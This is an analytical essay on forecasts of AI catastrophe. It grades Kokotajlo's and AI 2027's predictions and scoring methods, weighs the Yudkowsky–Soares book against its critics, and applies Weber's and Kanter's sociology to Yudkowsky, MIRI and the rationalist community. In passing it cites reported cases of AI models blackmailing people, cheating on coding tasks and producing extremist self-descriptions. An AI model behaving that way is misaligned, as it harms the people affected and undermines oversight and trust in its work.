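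A researcher could check a real series of forecasts by recording the probability a forecaster gave to one fixed question on each occasion and looking for runs in one direction. Kokotajlo's published medians allow a rough version of this check. Since January 2024 he has moved his forecast later three times and then earlier three times, counting a slight change in August 2026 and treating his similar figures for November 2025 and January 2026 as one. Six tosses of a fair coin would switch between heads and tails at most once in 12 of 64 possible sequences, or 19%. The pattern is therefore faint evidence that he adjusts to news gradually, and it is not evidence of a constant bias towards doom. AI Futures Project staff subtitled their April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which is the right thing for a forecaster to promise.

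AI Impacts has run four surveys, and the second, third and fourth each gave an earlier date than the one before. Three such moves in a row would happen by luck one time in eight, and different people answered each survey, so the pattern is weak evidence of predictable drift. Zvi's complaint that many of November's revisions were overdue is more serious. If he could see months earlier which way people would move, their probabilities were drifting predictably and they should have revised them sooner.

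A second check identifies forecasters who revise their probabilities too much. If someone starts at probability *p* and revises rationally until the question is settled, the squares of the changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for a starting probability of 40%. A forecaster who goes from 40% to 80%, back to 40% and up to 80% again has already reached 0.48. Exceeding the expected total once could be bad luck, but doing so repeatedly shows that the forecaster overreacts to new reports. The AI Futures Project publishes whole distributions, so an outsider who had saved each edition could calculate this total.

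### Extinction and the missing scorekeeper

Nobody will ever be able to confirm a forecast of human extinction, so judging people by their record on extinction rewards those who deny the risk. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For ordinary events, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For extinction, anyone alive to calculate the score will record an outcome of 0, so the score is always *p*², where *p* is the forecast probability. A forecaster who says 0% therefore always gets the best score, however great the danger was.

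A loan can partly solve the problem. Someone who puts the risk at 10% over a decade could borrow $100 now and promise to repay $111 at the end of the decade if the world survives, which is fair at those odds, ignoring ordinary interest. Willingness to take the loan shows whether pessimists believe their forecast, but not whether the forecast is correct.

Philosophers also disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence about the risk, since anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. The comparison of Hubinger with his rival assumes that it is evidence, because both could say in advance how likely a decade without a catastrophe was.

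Shariatmadari's (2025) Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies* lists Yudkowsky's missed nanotechnology date alongside Malthus and Y2K, but notes that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". A bad record doesn't prove a new forecast wrong, but the same argument would protect any prophet, so it isn't a reason for belief. Shlegeris's broader forecast is easier to test than Hubinger's because it includes smaller disasters, which people could survive to check.

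### "If anyone builds it"

In the central sentence of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if any company or group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on earth will die. The sentence, which segyges quotes in full in *Counting Arguments and AI*, includes no year or probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. If nobody builds one, the warning stays untested. If somebody does and everyone dies, it was true, but nobody will be left to record that. If somebody does and people live, it was false. The claim is therefore falsifiable in the strict sense, though nobody could ever confirm it. It is also easier to refute than a P(doom) of 50%, which would be consistent with a safe superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* attributes the lack of hedging partly to MIRI's leaders'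 belief that people are tired of cautious messages and would respond to a clear one. Other safety researchers think moderation lets them keep talking with companies and governments.

The wording gives defenders some room to deny that the forecast failed. If a company announces a superintelligence and nothing terrible follows, they could say that the machine was not really superintelligent, or that its methods were not like those of 2025.

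Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make predictions about the systems that exist now, since governments have to decide before the final test. They agree that demanding an unfriendly superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason in their book for making few such predictions. They distinguish the period before AI can kill everyone from the period after, and hold that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period but need them to work in the second, "on the first try". Barnett and colleagues reply that capability comes by degrees. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world either. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, and that people will notice problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

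Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from current systems in an online appendix, which lists six cases, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what one would expect if training gives AI systems alien drives, but not if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues object that all six behaviours are human ones. They are right that the list can't distinguish alien drives from human ones. It does count against the idea that companies can easily make their models nice, but how much depends on how rare the incidents are, and neither side had predicted a rate in advance.

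Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. But if blackmail by an AI raises the probability of their theory that AI has alien drives, the absence of blackmail has to lower it. Suppose a serious incident in a given year is 80% likely if AI has alien drives and 40% likely if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, an incident raises the theory's probability to 67%, and a year without one lowers it to 25%.

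Barnett and colleagues compare refusing to trust an AI's friendly behaviour with suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies is a poisoner. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody chose the colleague from many candidates for seeming generous. But they also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee today's language models or how easily companies would make them behave, and afterwards maintained that their theory had fitted the evidence. If that is accurate, it is a weakness that scholars of failed prophecy would recognise.

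For claims of this sort, Armstrong and Sotala suggest extracting a part that people can check, without weakening or exaggerating the argument. For the book, one candidate is the prediction that as AI models become more capable, they will pursue goals their makers tried to remove at least as often as before. Barnett and colleagues presumably expect this to happen less often. Yudkowsky and Soares might reject this version, because they think good behaviour before the dangerous point is weak evidence of good behaviour after it. The disagreement would then be about how sudden the dangerous point is, which observers can at least partly watch as AI improves.

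### Grading *AI 2027*

The best answer to the charge of unfalsifiability is that forecasters can predict the steps leading to a catastrophe, and other people can check those predictions. Kokotajlo did this in 2021 with a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. Among the exceptions, the United States restricted chip exports to China and an AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about two years earlier than he had predicted. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so his assessment is not independent.

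A more detailed scenario is easier to check but less likely to be true. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave the particular goals its fictional AI developed only about a 10% or 20% chance. He also described a problem with always choosing the most likely event. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who follows this rule leaves it out every month, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. So a reader would learn little by counting a scenario's false sentences. Kokotajlo and his co-authors instead ask whether events are roughly following the scenario, how fast they are moving compared with it, and how much that should change the forecast.

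The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantities its staff could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, though the staff admitted that some had been easy.

| Predicted in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of software repair, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% |
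| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| The leading company's rivals are 3–9 months behind | 0–2 months |
| Steady growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete | 104% of the predicted pace, or 66% against the graph first published |

The last row shows how much room for interpretation a marker can leave. The published graph contained an error, so the group also compared the results with a corrected curve. The report rightly gives both figures, but a reader could quote whichever one made the forecast look better or worse. The overall figure also depends on the weighting. It is 65% if each category counts equally and 75% if each prediction does, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power.

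In *AI 2027*, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and takes about 11 months. At 0.65 times that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues marked the scenario again and put progress at 70–90% of its pace, or about 75% in Kokotajlo's summary. Some of the improvement may be real, but they had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the software-repair score, one of the worst misses. They also named new failures. A survey of how prominent AI was in the public's mind had shown no change, and China had not carried out the merger of its AI projects described in the scenario's "China Wakes Up" section.

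By November the same group thought that AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario. That judgment rests on METR's study of Anthropic, which is hard for outsiders to check. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the study. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models had gained points on a combined test score 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any change, to 2.9. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the speed-up, but it removed the specific evidence from the public version.

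The scenario also gives figures for the end of 2026, including $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Even so, the group guessed in its first grading that the data by then would probably not show with high confidence whether the leap to superintelligence would begin in 2027.

Sceptics can register predictions too. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of that year nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully" improving itself, though both adverbs will make the forecast hard to score. Its writer had imagined gloating over *AI 2027* at Christmas 2027, but realised that this wouldn't count without a public forecast.

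### What good forecasts of benchmarks can prove

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress along with climate, nuclear and biological risks. Thirty-eight of the 172 questions now have answers. Both groups had thought the actual results on four AI tests were unlikely.

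| Result that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four surprises all depended on the same general progress in AI. Treated as one surprise, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 2.5 to 1, which moves an observer from even odds to 72% confidence in the experts. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide, so their low forecasts for AI don't come from a general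 doubt about technology.

The institute found the same error in a survey of late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts were wrong, but by less than these percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

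Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that some forecasts for 2025 were too high. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had also made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, which suggests that benchmarks can help decide between the two views. But two people may agree about every benchmark and still disagree about AGI because one of them thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters. The page identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize.

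Moving from forecasts about benchmarks to forecasts about extinction is an even bigger step. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and the probabilities they gave to various long-term catastrophes. The organisers had hoped that teams, prizes and months of argument would bring experts and superforecasters to agree, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. Accurate intermediate predictions therefore show that a person understands the pace of AI, but this evidence gives no reason to trust that person's P(doom) more than anyone else's.

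In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball objects that even arguing about the numbers is a mistake, because the AI industry has framed the question and the press assumes that the people who build the technology know best. In the tournament, experts did predict AI's test scores better than superforecasters did, but nothing in the results shows that they predict extinction better.

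### From a year to "soon"

Some religious groups stopped naming dates after several had failed. The Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, have set no year since 1975, after four failed dates, but still teach that the end is near. Saying only that the end will come "soon" protects a group because there is no particular day when the belief can fail or when doubtful members have a reason to leave. It also makes the belief less urgent, so few people will do something as drastic as selling their houses.

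Yudkowsky has also moved from giving a range of years for his own AI to giving a warning without dates. Unlike "soon", his later wording names the act that would cause the catastrophe, so followers have something to prevent as well as await. The AI Futures Project has mostly done the opposite, giving more numbers, except on extinction. The race ending of *AI 2027* had people dying in 2030, while the revised forecast that HotNews.ro reported in January 2026 gave 2034 for superintelligence and no date for extinction.

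The group's rule of assuming the fastest feasible development also makes its forecasts harder to judge, because the group is campaigning for the companies to slow down. If the companies pause and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, Kokotajlo could say that nobody tested the forecast. Martin similarly credited her group with preventing the flood when it didn't come. Outsiders couldn't check her explanation, but they could check whether the companies had paused.

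## Leaders, personal authority and its transfer to organisations

Few people have the time or training to check the case that AI will kill everyone, so many rely on somebody who has thought about it for longer. Relying on an expert is ordinary, and it differs from following a prophet. Many millenarian groups begin with a prophet, as Martin's and Jensen's did. The German sociologist Max Weber set out the usual way of telling experts from prophets in a work published in 1922, two years after his death.

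### Weber's three types of authority

Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, sorts authority by the reason people accept it. Under *legal* authority, people obey rules, and obey officials only within the limits of their office. Under *traditional* authority, they obey a chief whose position is sacred by custom. *Charismatic* authority rests on devotion to one person, whom followers credit with exceptional or even supernatural gifts. Weber's definition doesn't require the person to actually have these gifts, and his examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a sophisticated swindler.

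Charismatic authority lasts only while followers recognise it, but they regard recognition as a duty, and the leader regards anyone who withholds it as neglecting that duty. The leader also has to keep providing proof, originally through miracles. A leader who fails for long, or whose followers get no benefit, will probably lose this authority. Floods and droughts suggested that a Chinese emperor wasn't the legitimate Son of Heaven, so he had to do public penance for them.

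A leader of this kind calls disciples and doesn't appoint staff. The disciples have no ranks, salaries or rulebook, live on gifts or plunder, and look down on a steady income. None of this can last. Followers want the community to continue, and the inner circle wants families and secure positions. The problem becomes acute when the leader goes, and Weber lists six ways in which groups find a successor:

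- They search for someone with the right signs, as Tibetans do for a new Dalai Lama.
- They consult an oracle or draw lots.
- The leader names a successor.
- The inner circle chooses one and the community accepts the choice, as with early bishops.
- The gift passes to the leader's relatives.
- A ritual such as ordination passes it on, so that people trust the office whatever they think of its holder.

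*Routinization* continues after the succession. The group tests and trains recruits, creates paid posts and arranges regular funding, and its staff become a clergy separate from the laity. Weber considered these changes more fundamental than the choice of a successor.

Weber's distinction between authority and influence matters especially for a community of bloggers and researchers. In his account, a person has authority when others are likely to obey their commands whatever they think of the content. He excludes influence that comes from being better at something, such as skill in discussion. Persuading readers therefore counts as influence, and anyone who wants to show that a writer has charismatic authority must find people who accept the writer's conclusions because of who stated them.

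| Feature | Sign of a charismatic leader | Sign of an expert or an official |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | People accept a claim because of who made it and treat doubters as disloyal | People ask for reasons and accept some claims without others |
| Proof | Repeated failure ends the leader's authority | An expert loses some credibility, and an official stays until the rules remove him |
| Staff | The leader calls people for their personal gifts | An organisation hires trained people and promotes them |
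| Money | Gifts, with contempt for regular income | Budgets and salaries |
| Obligations | New duties on the leader's word | Duties that come from a contract |
| Succession | A crisis when the leader goes | Somebody else fills the post |

### Yudkowsky and his readers

Yudkowsky gained his following mainly by writing. The blog posts that led to LessWrong, collected as the Sequences, taught readers a way of reasoning. Between 2010 and 2015 he also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long online fan fiction in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would. It gave people with no interest in AI a reason to read him.

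Followers who know a leader only from a screen can still be devoted, but the content of the Sequences is evidence against Yudkowsky's having charismatic authority. Much of it was available elsewhere, whereas Martin's followers could get their messages only from her. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has criticised Yudkowsky, had already come across Bayes' theorem, research on cognitive biases and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in college classes and his own reading.

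Yudkowsky's early recruiting looked more like Weber's account. In 1999 he approved every member of his Singularitarian mailing list himself. In a 2005 essay for people who wanted to program the institute's AI, he wrote that the few he needed would "have to be brilliant", and that he knew people who had understood his theory at the first attempt but still lacked the ability. Weber writes that charisma can be tested in a recruit but not taught. Yudkowsky both designed the theory and judged who was good enough for it, although any difficult project needs talented people.

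The post of April 2022 about "death with dignity" tested his influence more publicly. Its title announced a new strategy for MIRI. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, summarises it in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, the right aim is to maximise the *log odds* of survival, and people should do so by thinking in terms of dying with dignity. If *p* is the probability of survival, the log odds are

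ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, moving from a 1% to a 2% chance counts for about as much as moving from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds. Someone who expects to fail can therefore still do useful work.

Some readers took the post almost as an instruction. One asked, "completely seriously", how LessWrong users could help with the new strategy, and another wrote that it had brought them to tears. Garfinkel argues that the post contained no significant new arguments, so the reaction shows the power of deference, and that he can't imagine it having such an effect if anyone else had written it. But Yudkowsky had said much the same thing, in similar words, in a widely read discussion the previous November. If his name alone had caused the alarm, readers should have been alarmed then. The title and the date, 1 April, probably contributed, since readers couldn't tell how much of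 the post was a joke.

The reply on LessWrong is a good example of how other readers treated him. Its writer judges his claims one at a time, which disciples don't usually do with a prophet's sayings. The writer accepts the first two for the sake of argument but rejects the third because the phrase sounds "demotivating and depressing".

A MIRI employee then published a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares had approved. It said that MIRI did not tell its researchers how pessimistic to be, and that they didn't need either man's permission to choose a line of research. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample is small and self-selected, but the estimates differ considerably, with the implied chance of survival ranging from 2% to 34%.

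Weber's prophet demands new obligations, but when somebody in the November discussion asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign safety researchers if he were their dictator, he replied, "I don't know." He was more confident in judging other people's work, and thought nearly everyone in the field was avoiding the hard problems. He made exceptions for two researchers, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, but predicted that both would fail. Some readers complained that this left them with nothing to do, and wanted more direction than he was willing to give.

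### Garfinkel's case against deference

In June 2022 Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He accepted the reasons for trusting Yudkowsky, who has probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else and, with Bostrom, did the most to develop the subject. But he argued that Yudkowsky also had a record of dramatic and overconfident claims, starting with the missed dates for nanotechnology and AI. In 2001, for example, the Singularity Institute promised in its documentation for Flare, a programming language it was developing, that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's later estimates of doom rested on arguments that assumed a very sudden leap in AI ability, which many researchers no longer expect.

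Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has long studied the subject. He worried most about newcomers, and about *deference cascades*, in which people copy a view from someone who has already copied it. He thought excessive pessimism would distort priorities, make people anxious and drive recruits away. He noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against it, but reported meeting people who believed that Yudkowsky was virtually the only person able to think clearly about alignment. Though anecdotal, this report is the clearest sign of charisma in the debate.

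The safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for a pioneer, since people who make no bold claims can't get them wrong. He thought readers should discount Yudkowsky's confidence but then take his general view of the world more seriously than almost anyone else's. His evidence was that the EA community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This argument is circular if deference caused the shift, as Garfinkel suspected. Ngo's point about pioneers is better, but Garfinkel argued that people can be early because they are overconfident, so the first person to take an idea seriously may not be the best judge of how likely it is.

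Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, disputed Ngo's suggestion that the exact numbers rarely matter. Suppose that AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone. Work to prevent extinction by a pandemic then matters only in the remaining 0.01% of cases, which makes it 10,000 times less valuable than it would be without the AI risk. At a 50% risk from AI, it is only half as valuable. (The 99.99% was Shah's guess at Yudkowsky's opinion.)

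Ngo answered with an example about funding work that is useful only if Yudkowsky is right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives his own key claims a 90% chance and Ngo gives them 10%. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and then gives it 30% of the weight gets

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2

This makes the work about twice as valuable as it would be on Ngo's figure alone, which is a small difference in grant-making. Both calculations are correct, but Shah's applies to people who adopt Yudkowsky's number unchanged, while Ngo's applies to people who discount it first.

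Ngo and Shah both said that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, even though Ngo was defending him. They were arguing about what percentage of a reader's trust he deserved, a question that followers of a charismatic leader in Weber's sense would consider disloyal. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, but he stood by his view of Yudkowsky's track record.

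### Whom community members say they follow

Four months later, two forum users launched a survey with the post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. They asked people to be open about their sources and offered sample phrases, including one for people who simply adopt Cotra's dates because she seems to have studied the question longest. In the survey, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the three sources they deferred to most on when advanced AI would arrive (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023).

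The respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next, well ahead of the rest. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

If Yudkowsky were the prophet of these communities, he should have come first in the survey. But the survey was a poor test of his authority because it was about dates, and he dislikes naming years. His influence lies in how likely he thinks doom is, and nobody seems to have run the same survey about P(doom).

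The answers are also weak evidence of independence. People volunteered to take part, and a commenter pointed out that they may enjoy saying they have their own view. Another admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had "trickled down" into what felt like a personal opinion. Even so, Cotra was known for a long report with a method that others could rerun, which followers can't do with a revelation. One of the sample phrases describes somebody putting their own numbers into it and getting 2030.

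### Bostrom, MacAskill and the company heads

Bostrom did as much as Yudkowsky to spread the idea of AI risk, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew heavily on Yudkowsky's arguments. He held an academic post and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which gave him a kind of authority that Yudkowsky, who has no degree, never had. Readers could defer to the university as well as to him. Bostrom was not in either of the leading groups in the 2022 survey.

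William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, faced something like Weber's test of proof in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a donor, and MacAskill had encouraged him when he was a student to earn money for charity. The organisations that MacAskill had helped to found, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, carried on under their own staff and boards. Weber would expect this of a movement whose authority had already passed into offices, though it doesn't show how individual members felt about MacAskill.

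The heads of the AI companies have legal authority. Their employees follow instructions because of a contract, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees may have overridden the board out of personal loyalty, or to protect their shares, whose value was at risk. Weber warns that people may support a leader out of self-interest, and in this case it is unclear how much each motive mattered.

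Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The colleagues could have been disciples following a leader, or the group could simply have agreed about safety. Neither company shows the hostility to regular income that Weber associates with charismatic authority.

### MIRI's offices

MIRI separated its management from its founder well before it had to replace him. Krakovna (2015) reported in *MIRI’s New Executive Director* that Luke Muehlhauser stepped down in 2015 after three years in charge to take a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that Nate Soares replaced him. In *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, Soares cited his management experience, which included leading a robotics team, managing two volunteer theatres and co-founding "a startup or two". He also said that he would rely on the board, the advisers and Muehlhauser.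 The handover resembled an ordinary change of office-holder, with everyone wishing Muehlhauser well in his new job.

Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, on a trial basis from February and officially in June. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, he joined in 2012, soon after a master's degree in engineering, and rose through programme management to chief operating officer. This differs from Weber's description of a charismatic staff, which has "no career, no promotion".

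The same announcement made Yudkowsky chair of the board, to reflect "the de facto reality" that his views carried great weight. MIRI thus admitted that his influence exceeded his previous position and made it official, which in principle lets other board members limit it. Because Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical work was promising, the board also gave each of them a research budget. This differs from Weber's account of conflict between two charismatic leaders, in which only one can be right and the other has done wrong.

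Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* shows that the institute has been willing to drop much of its doctrine. From about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities, including the rationalist one. It then moved to mathematical research on alignment, and in 2017 to a programme with more engineering. In 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky kept leading roles, though under new titles from 2023, and the institute turned to policy. The official document includes a dissent by a staff member, who argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength. This openness doesn't look like charismatic rule, but nobody seems to have lost much authority over the failure, as Weber's test of proof would predict for charismatic leaders.

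Bourgon, as MIRI's chief executive, submitted a *Written statement* to a US Senate forum on AI in November 2023, but the public still knows MIRI mainly through its founder, Yudkowsky. His article in *TIME* in March 2023 was the magazine's most-read page for a week. One commenter on the strategy update praised Bourgon's "grounded" manner in an interview and hoped he could nudge Yudkowsky towards it, because the *TIME* article hadn't seemed professional enough. Weber expected friction between an office and a founder's personal gifts, and this is a very mild case.

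### Funders, fellowships and the end of an institute

The Future of Humanity Institute had offices and salaried staff at Oxford, but it closed on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom still had his readers, but the institute depended on an organisation he did not control. Weber's account of routinization emphasises security and does not prepare a reader for this danger. The institute's ideas survived because other organisations already employed people to work on them.

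The most important of these carriers are the funders. Weber says that prophets live on voluntary gifts, and MIRI's income also comes from gifts, but a foundation's staff compare applicants and write reports before they pay. Three of the five people whom the 2022 respondents named most often, Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky, belonged to what the survey's organisers called the "Open Philanthropy cluster", by which they meant only that the three held related views. Still, members were taking their dates partly from people close to the field's largest source of money, and a researcher has more to lose by disagreeing with a funder than with a blogger. Karnofsky had publicly doubted the case for AI risk before he changed his mind.

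Training has changed even more since 1999. Soares wrote a research guide for students who wanted to start working on alignment. Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI hired in 2023 to manage its research, had spent eight months at SERI MATS, a fellowship that trains alignment researchers. Guides and fellowships make sense only if people can learn the skill, and Weber says that this is normal for officials but impossible for charisma.

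AI alignment has no agreed textbook, so whoever chooses a newcomer's first reading has considerable influence. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, whereas Shah would give it more than 50%. He also thought each of them might consider the other's choice of reading harmful. An organiser of an introductory course has to side with one of them, and students may never learn that the organiser made this choice.

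### Charisma or intellectual prestige

*Intellectual prestige* is respect for someone's skill at a subject, which people give freely and can withdraw in part. Most of the evidence fits prestige better than charisma. Members dispute Yudkowsky's claims one by one, and even his defenders discount his numbers. Nothing in the deference debate suggests that he controls where readers live, whom they see or what they earn, although a few small groups at the edge of the rationalist community have had leaders who controlled such things. During the pandemic MIRI acquired a house in the country for staff who wanted to leave the city, and Bourgon ran it.

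Prestige does not easily explain a few facts about Yudkowsky's authority. Prestige normally rests on results that others in the field can judge, but his early technical work produced little that anyone now uses, and nobody can yet confirm his central prediction. Respect for an expert should also fall after several large errors in the same field. His admirers can reply that he noticed an important problem twenty years before most people, an achievement that doesn't depend on the dates he predicted. This explains why people read him, but not the belief that hardly anyone else can think about the subject.

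An experiment could test whether forum members defer to Yudkowsky because of his charisma or because they trust his expertise. Researchers could show them the same unfamiliar argument under his name, a less famous researcher's name or no name, and measure how far their opinions moved. Under either explanation, his name should make an argument about AI more persuasive. Charisma would be the better explanation if his name helped as much with arguments about diet or the economy, or if readers rated a deliberately bad argument under his name as highly as a good one. Weber thought the most revealing test was what happens to a following once its leader is gone, and that test will come when Yudkowsky stops writing.

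## Practices that bind members to rationalist and effective altruist life

Some rationalists and effective altruists give away a tenth of their income, retrain for a new career or move in with other members, though people can accept Yudkowsky's arguments about AI without changing how they live. Sociologists use the term *commitment mechanism* for a practice that makes members more willing to stay, contribute and conform. Rosabeth Moss Kanter developed the idea to explain why some communes lasted for generations while others soon collapsed.

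### Kanter's communes

Kanter published *Commitment and Community* in 1972, when young Americans were founding hippie communes. To learn what makes a commune last, she studied thirty American communes of the nineteenth century, counting as successful those that survived at least 25 years, about one generation. A Kirkus review from the time names the Shakers, Oneida, New Harmony and Brook Farm among her cases. The communes that lasted were the best organised and asked the most of their members.

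Kanter used "commitment" to mean a match between what a person wants to do and what the group needs that person to do. Her earlier article, *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), divides the task of building commitment into three parts: keeping people in the group, attaching them to each other, and getting them to accept the group's rules. Two mechanisms serve each part. The article calls the last of the six "surrender", and her book calls it "transcendence".

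| Task | Mechanism | What members do | Typical practice in a commune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping people in | Sacrifice | Give something up as the price of belonging | Abstaining from alcohol or sex |
| Keeping people in | Investment | Put in resources that they would lose by leaving | Signing over property |
| Attaching them to each other | Renunciation | Loosen ties that compete with the group | Limiting contact with outsiders |
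| Attaching them to each other | Communion | Work, eat and celebrate together | Shared labour and ritual |
| Getting them to accept the rules | Mortification | Open their private selves to the group's judgment | Confession |
| Getting them to accept the rules | Transcendence | Feel part of something greater than themselves | Worship and a shared doctrine |

*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reviews several weaknesses that later scholars found in Kanter's test. According to Andelson, one of these critics, Kanter counted the practices in each commune without measuring how strong each one was. She also recorded a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time, which could make useless practices look effective. If every commune adopted one new rule each decade, a commune that lasted fifty years would end with five rules and one that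 lasted ten years with one, even if the rules did nothing to help either survive.

Hall reanalysed Kanter's data in 1988 and found two routes to commitment, a common ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers. Many of the famous long-lived communes began as religious sects that had emigrated together from one region of Europe, so their members had reasons to stay together before the communes had any rules.

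Rubin and colleagues also object to measuring success by survival, because a commune can last for decades without doing what its founders intended. They surveyed present-day communities, obtained 215 usable responses, and concluded that how a community makes decisions matters most. But they measured success by thirteen ratings of the decision-making process, such as whether it was fair and easy to understand, so they were very likely to find that decision-making mattered.

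Many older studies found that religious communes outlived secular ones. In one study of 143 communes founded or running between 1776 and 1900, 63% of the religious communes survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, tested this on 454 modern American communes by checking which of those listed in a 1995 directory still existed in 2000. Once they allowed for other differences, religion had no significant direct effect, but a commune's size, age and land ownership did matter. However, five years is a short period, and the directory left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most durable religious communities.

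### Why a group might gain from pointless rules

In *Sacrifice and stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone explained how strict groups could be strong even if their rules achieved nothing directly. He treated religion as a *club good*, which members produce together and enjoy more when the others take part eagerly. Such a group attracts free riders, who enjoy the company and leave the work to others. Odd clothes or a ban on drinking are a small burden for people whose lives already centre on the group, but a large one for people whose lives are mostly elsewhere. Half-hearted members therefore leave, and those who remain have fewer distractions.

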